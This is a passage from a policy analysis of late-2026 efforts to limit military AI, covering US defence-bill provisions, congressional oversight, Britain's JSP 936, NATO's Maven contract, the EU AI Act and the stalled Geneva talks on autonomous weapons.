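- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement

The text would also put the directive's senior-level reviews into law, set criteria for testing, and create a database of failures and near misses. It still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

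These features define "appropriate" judgment more precisely. An officer who sends armed drones into a defined area for an hour may satisfy the present directive. Under the Senate text, somebody would also need to be able to supervise the drones and stop them. That is difficult once a drone has lost its radio link, which is when armed forces most want autonomy. Whether such a drone complies would depend largely on whether aborting its attack after losing contact counts as an adequate fail-safe.

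Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, proposed much of this language. He had introduced it on 4 June as the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee text mainly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed but includes substantial parts of Kelly's. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that his amendment would effectively override Trump's June memorandum, which told the Pentagon to remove barriers to rapid deployment and to rewrite the directive. The amendment would certainly stop a new directive from going below the statutory minimum, but the Pentagon would still be the first to decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

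The Senate text bans using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A model could still recommend targets for such a weapon, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid that.

It would also prohibit the Pentagon from using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The word "profile" fits the example of ten million dossiers better than any wording in OpenAI's published contract. But the Arms Control Association finds the protections against surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills, including one by Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Vague wording could allow incidental collection. The NDAA governs the Pentagon, so the FBI could probably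 still build the profiles.

### The stalled bill and the November elections

The House passed its version on 22 July, by 216–212 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) and by 219–206 according to MeriTalk. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked a motion to begin debate, in protest over the war with Iran. The vote was 50–46 in favor, but the motion needed 60 votes. The AI rules were therefore part of a stalled bill that their sponsors' own party opposed. Kelly had voted against it in committee, objecting to its cost and to what he called "another blank check" for the administration.

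Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text in early December. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", but Congress had not agreed on how much to spend. It also had to decide whether to create a military command for autonomous systems, and members of both parties wanted to add limits on chip exports to China. Negotiators could easily trade away AI safeguards for agreement on these other issues.

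If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress starts again. Democrats won both houses on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259–173 or more in the House and at least 56–44 in the Senate. Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's AI rules, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith is in line to chair its House counterpart and has promised to bring back an investigations subcommittee and examine contracts with private companies.

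So supporters of statutory limits may get a better bill by waiting, but it may not become law. Without Republican votes, Democrats are four short of the 60 they need to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 290 votes in the House, 31 more than these margins give them, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more. Their best leverage is that Trump also wants a defence bill.

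### Arguments over writing limits into law

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Slotkin and the other Democratic sponsors also want limits that don't depend on who runs the Pentagon. Legislators have to vote for such limits in public, and they would cover even open-weight models, which have no supplier to object to how the military uses them. Statutory limits would also give soldiers a clearer reason to refuse an order, since a breach of a statute is easier to recognise than a breach of an unpublished contract.

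A badly drafted definition in a law can cause problems for years. S. 4697, a U.S. Senate bill from June, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because of the word "or", a tank whose camera only picks out enemy vehicles for a human gunner might count. The Pentagon could correct such a mistake in a directive within weeks, while Congress usually has to wait for next year's defense bill. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the Senate's version of the bill more rigid in places than the House's. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to review them. That would limit the damage from bad drafting, but a good rule could lapse just because Congress was busy.

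A separate objection is that required tests delay the use of new models. If a developer releases a new version every three months and the tests take two months, users would be one version behind two-thirds of the time. That may be a serious handicap in cyber defence, where an attacker can use the latest model at once. The delay matters less for a targeting aid, which the buyer would want to freeze and retest anyway.

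Opponents can also argue that rivals accept no such rules. This is a reason not to require human judgment in the middle of a fight, when an enemy's drones may react faster than any operator. But it is a weak argument against requiring records and failure reports or banning the profiling of Americans, because none of these rules slows a weapon down.

Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* suggests another drawback of reporting, which is that companies might hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon if it had to report the models' weaknesses widely. Congress could reduce that problem by keeping early reports confidential, though outsiders would then learn less.

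### Waivers and classified reports

Even a strict rule can allow waivers. Congress passed sanctions on Russia in September, and by the autumn Trump had issued a waiver in Moscow's favour, according to War on the Rocks. The Senate text does not specify whether the deputy defence secretary could still waive Directive 3000.09's reviews.

For now, the notice that section 1061 requires for each waiver must be unclassified and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the Pentagon can put further details in a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress did not require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. A waiver described as lasting six months could therefore run for five years without a second notice.

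Congress has other ways to learn what the Pentagon is doing. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, so committee members should know whether the Pentagon has rewritten it as Trump ordered, even though the public does not. A law from the following year requires annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029. Members who learn something alarming from a classified report can question officials in private or hold up other business, but they cannot easily take their case to voters.

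### Money, investigators and subpoenas

War on the Rocks reports that the administration has responded to parts of the fiscal 2026 act by denying that Congress has the authority to limit the administration's power, or by refusing to follow Congress's directions. Congress can make the Pentagon obey only through appropriations, oversight or, in the extreme case, impeachment.

Money is the most direct of these. An appropriations act can bar the use of its funds for a given practice, such as buying Americans' location data, and officials who spend money that Congress has withheld risk criminal penalties. That is a strong deterrent in theory, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, has to bring the case. Congress also uses smaller penalties, such as the several provisions in the Senate's bill that limit officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These may get an overdue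 report delivered, but a defence secretary who considers a restriction on AI dangerous or unconstitutional will probably accept the travel limits rather than comply.

Congress can undermine its own rules by not funding them. The Senate text would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that autonomous systems work against "adaptive adversaries", but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

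Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can audit classified programmes and interview staff who would not talk to a journalist. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some national security matters, but Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

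If officials won't answer, congressional committees can ask the companies instead, for example by requesting Maven's error logs from Palantir or the signed version of OpenAI's February contract from OpenAI. On 20 November Trump made this harder with Executive Order 14438. Greenberg Traurig's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements For Federal Contractors Responding To Congress* (2026) explains that contractors must now tell the White House and the agency that hired them about any congressional request concerning their government work. They must also withhold communications that either considers protected by executive privilege. A company that disobeys may lose its contracts and its right to bid for new ones.

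Congress can still issue subpoenas under the order, and a company that ignores one may be in contempt. The order also covers only privileged communications. In August the Justice Department itself advised that the privilege covers private advisers' communications only if they are confidential, concern presidential decisions and involve the president or his direct advisers, according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress*. Maven's error logs are very unlikely to meet that test. But the order sets no deadline for the executive's review, according to Snell & Wilmer lawyers cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. A company could therefore wait months for instructions, and the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute it for contempt when it was obeying the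 White House.

### What judges will decide

Courts can order the Pentagon to follow a statute, but only if somebody with the right to sue asks them to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought the case could not show that the government would intercept their own messages. If the Pentagon secretly profiled Americans, they would face the same problem. Congress could help by giving people a right to sue and requiring the Pentagon to eventually tell them that it had profiled them, although agencies would resist telling anyone they still suspected.

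Victims of a mistaken strike have even less chance in court. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because hearing it would have required judging the president's decision to attack, which the court regarded as a political question. A lawsuit by families from Minab would probably fail for similar reasons, even if Congress had required better checks on targets.

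Judges also tend to defer to the executive on whether something endangers national security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld one of Anthropic's two designations. Anthropic could still get a hearing because it could show what the designations cost it. Suppliers have money, evidence and a financial reason to sue. If Congress barred the Pentagon from designating a company solely for refusing a particular use, a judge would have to decide only why officials acted, not whether the company was dangerous. Neither the House nor the Senate text for fiscal 2027 appears to include such a protection.

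## What other governments and international agreements have done

Congress can bind only American officials. An ally that buys the same models has to write its own rules, and any limit on Chinese or Russian forces needs their governments' consent.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain has published some of the most detailed rules on military AI of any American ally. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. It covers image recognition, planning aids and other decision-support software, but not common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk. A tool that summarises routine reports would therefore probably be exempt until somebody used the summaries for targeting.

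The directive requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" but doesn't set an error rate. The more heavily people will rely on a system, the stronger the evidence must be, and the officials responsible for the risk decide whether it is strong enough. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, staff must work out how military conditions differ from the ones it was built for and test how much its performance drops under them.

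Buyers of a frontier model need that test, but the passage covers only machines that move. The corresponding passage for digital systems, which include language models, says only that teams "should" identify the conditions in which the AI is meant to work. It does warn that believable but wrong output may mislead an operator. Staff must also label any document that AI helped to produce. When software advises an operator, staff should identify other sources for the same information, the kind of check that was missing at Minab.

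The directive requires clear human responsibility for each system. Every major part of the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry also expects users as well as engineers to take part in testing, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains in a summary for suppliers.

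The cover note calls the directive's requirements an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. A team that cannot meet a requirement may assess the extra risk and manage it instead. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not open to the public in July 2025, according to Military Ethics, a website produced with the ministry's research laboratory. The ministry writes the rules it has to follow, so it could relax them without asking Parliament, much as the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09.

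### NATO buys Maven

JSP 936 also argues that allies will find it easier to trust one another's systems if they follow a common approach. NATO had agreed on one in October 2021, adopting six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, each AI application should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested for those uses for as long as it is in service.

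On 25 March 2025, a NATO agency signed a contract with Palantir for a version of the Maven Smart System, which includes language models. It signed on behalf of Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that would run the alliance's wars. NATO took six months from stating its requirement to signing and called this one of the fastest purchases in its history.

NATO has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the principles shaped it, for instance by requiring logs or a separate test for each use. Two of the principles look hard to apply to Maven. One requires explicit, well-defined uses, but the American version spread from intelligence to logistics and budgets, which makes that requirement hard to meet unless somebody tests each addition. NATO can switch Maven off, as governability requires, but a headquarters that has reorganised its staff around the software may depend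 on it too much to do so.

### Why the EU AI Act leaves out armies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, with fines for companies that break it, but it does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and member governments normally decide EU defence policy unanimously. The Act's preamble also describes international law as the more suitable framework for military AI.

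The word "exclusively" means that the Act still covers general models sold to civilians, such as Gemini, which Google sells to European businesses. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An army that uses the same model gets some benefit from that work. But the Act does not require anyone to check whether the model can tell a missile launcher from a farm truck, and it would not cover a version built only for armed forces. If an army lends its software to the police, the Act applies to what the police do with it.

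### China's narrow definition

In a December 2021 position paper, China urged states to keep weapons under human control and told the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Its proposals on autonomous weapons are much narrower than the paper suggests. In July 2022, it told the Geneva talks that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

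Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. A drone swarm that picks its own targets but can be recalled lacks at least one of them, so China could support the ban and still build the swarm.

Less is known about China's own controls. Its 2023 rules on generative AI govern services offered to the public. The armed forces have had general regulations on testing equipment since February 2022, but they have published nothing like JSP 936 to explain how those apply to a language model. The Communist Party insists on absolute control over the armed forces, which gives it a reason to be careful with models that behave unpredictably, though it might equally decide that software is easier to control than officers.

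### One declaration and three summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states say they will give each system well-defined uses, test it rigorously throughout its life, train staff to avoid automation bias, and be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves. They do not have to report on whether they do so.

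Also in February 2023, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an initiative it leads with South Korea. Support has since declined, as RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) records:

| Summit | States endorsing the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
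| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 by late February | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 states that attended in A Coruña signed on the day, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. By July, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 signatories. Russia, India and Israel are not among them, nor are eight of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and all three Baltic states. Finland, Norway and Ukraine did sign, so fear of Russia can't be the whole reason those eight did not.

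RSIS, a research school in Singapore, attributes the decline partly to the summit's long delay and to worse US relations with China and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones to accept them.

REAIM (2026), a voluntary document that few states signed, is more practical than its predecessors. It asks states to link each system to the uses they have tested it for, put testing requirements into their procurement rules, keep audit trails and report incidents. It says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the degree of human involvement should take account of training and fatigue. An analyst is a weaker safeguard at the end of a 12-hour shift than at the start.

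### Votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored two resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025. The second called for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. These resolutions involve states that never attended the summits, but they are not binding.

The votes can still show where governments disagree. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on resolution 80/23, about AI and nuclear weapons. In October 2026, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. That support was not enough to start negotiations in Geneva a month later.

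### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols include one on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28% (0.99¹²⁸).

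In September 2026 an expert group finished a report for the convention's review conference. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. That requirement was probably the closest the talks had come to covering software like Maven.

The conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

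*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for a group that favours a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the last night the majority gave up one phrase after another. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions". Under the text as it stood at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

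Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. But according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia obstructed in bad faith while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true if Washington wanted an agreement but not a binding one. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to it. Britain, France and Germany reportedly preferred a non-binding text.

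The group of experts now has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest.

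Nakamitsu is right that nobody has ruled out a treaty, but the states that objected in November will still have a veto in 2028, and two more years of investment in these weapons will give them more reason to use it.

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers decision support? | Duty to test? | Verification? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | No | Yes | Political commitment | None between states | Yes | No |
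| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Political commitment | None | Yes, as author | No |
| A Coruña document, 2026 | No | Yes | Recommendation | None | No | No |
| UN resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | No | Yes, as part of military AI | None | None | UN member | UN member |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Undecided | Aimed at autonomous weapons | None yet | None yet | Yes | Yes |

The documents covering the software that armed forces use most are not legally binding. Only one process that includes both the United States and China might produce binding rules, and it deals with a different kind of system.

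### Agreements about software nobody can count

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could check how many missiles each side had because missiles are large, stay in one place or move slowly, and each had its own identification number. An AI model, by contrast, is a file, and a ten-gigabit connection can copy a one-terabyte model in less than 15 minutes.

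A government could publish a hash of the model it tested, which is a short code computed from the model file. Any change to the file would change the code, so an inspector could confirm that a particular server holds the tested version. But inspectors couldn't confirm that no other server holds a different model. If a state used one of its 200 data centres for a forbidden kind of targeting, inspecting 18 at random would give a 9% chance of reaching the right one, and its computers would look much like those in the other 199.

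The remaining option is agreements that states have their own reasons to keep, and human control of nuclear launch is the obvious candidate. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first version of the Political Declaration contained a similar commitment, but the November 2023 revision dropped it, and the A Coruña document omits the subject. Nuclear-armed states seem to object more to letting anyone else set conditions on their arsenals than to human control itself.

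Nobody could verify such a pledge, but a leader would have to be reckless to break it, since a false launch could destroy the leader's own country. Under the rule from the earlier payoff table, a state that expects a harm of 1.8 adopts a system only if it thinks the probability that its rival will adopt one is above 0.8. If the state believed a pledge enough to lower that estimate from 0.9 to 0.7, it would decide not to adopt the system.

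The pledge also covers only the final step, the decision to launch. A president with ten minutes to decide would still control the launch, as the pledge requires, even if a model's summary wrongly reported an attack with high confidence. States could extend the pledge to warning systems, for example by guaranteeing that officers always see the sensor readings as well as any summary.

Shared test methods would help prevent accidents, which endanger even states that do not use military AI. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, set a precedent in December 1962 when he publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install something similar. Governments could likewise exchange advice on how to plant false targets in an exercise, or how many trials justify a claimed error rate, without handing over any images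 or models. Better testing would also make a rival's weapons work better, which is easier to accept when the tests cover safeguards against unintended attacks than when they cover accuracy in general.

Channels for reporting incidents need even less trust. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea and on yearly meetings to review complaints, and dangerous encounters became less common. A similar agreement for AI would let one side quickly report that a drone or cyber agent had left its authorised area by mistake. The A Coruña document calls only for states to consider such arrangements.

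An attacker can use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. Suppose half of all such incidents are malfunctions, and the state responsible reports every malfunction but also claims one after half of its deliberate attacks. A call then raises the probability that the incident was a malfunction from 50% to only 67%. Logs that are hard to fake would raise it further, so the channel works best for states that already keep good records for their own purposes.

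### What American suppliers leave allies to decide

A smaller state that buys an American system can still decide which tasks to use it for, what data to put in, how to test it and who approves a strike. In NATO operations, member states have long kept a national officer, known as the red card holder, who can refuse a target that breaks that country's rules. But an officer who receives targets at Maven's speed has as much trouble checking them as any other reviewer.

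Those national rules can be stricter than American ones. Most European states have ratified Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons, and they are also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Software that satisfies the Pentagon may lack records that a Dutch or Danish lawyer needs. The ally has to ask for those records in its own contract, with much less money to spend than the Pentagon has.

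An ally cannot decide how the developer trains the model, when it retires a version, or whether Washington lets the service continue. In March 2025 the US government paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and the American satellite company Maxar cut Ukrainian users off from images supplied through a government programme. Access came back within days, but Ukraine had no say in the interruption, which came in the middle of a war. The White House memorandum of June 2026 protects the American government against suppliers that alter or disable a military system without its approval. A foreign customer gets that protection only if it can negotiate for it, and no contract with Palantir would bind the American president.

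A state can reduce this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own servers, where nobody abroad can switch it off. France has gone further and signed an agreement with Mistral, a developer in Paris, to supply its armed forces with models that run on French infrastructure. Both options may mean accepting a weaker model, and the chips will probably still be American designs, so the state would still depend on Washington for its next generation of computers.

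Smaller states can also share the work of vetting what they buy. Labelling the 12,000 test images in the earlier sample contract took 2,000 hours of analysts' time, which would be 100 hours each if split among 20 allies. These states could also demand the same terms. If they all refused to buy targeting software without a recorded human check, Palantir would have a commercial reason to add one, even though American diplomats removed that requirement from the text in Geneva. The plan depends on the biggest European buyers, and a procurement rule may suit them better than a treaty because each government could still suspend the rule in an emergency.
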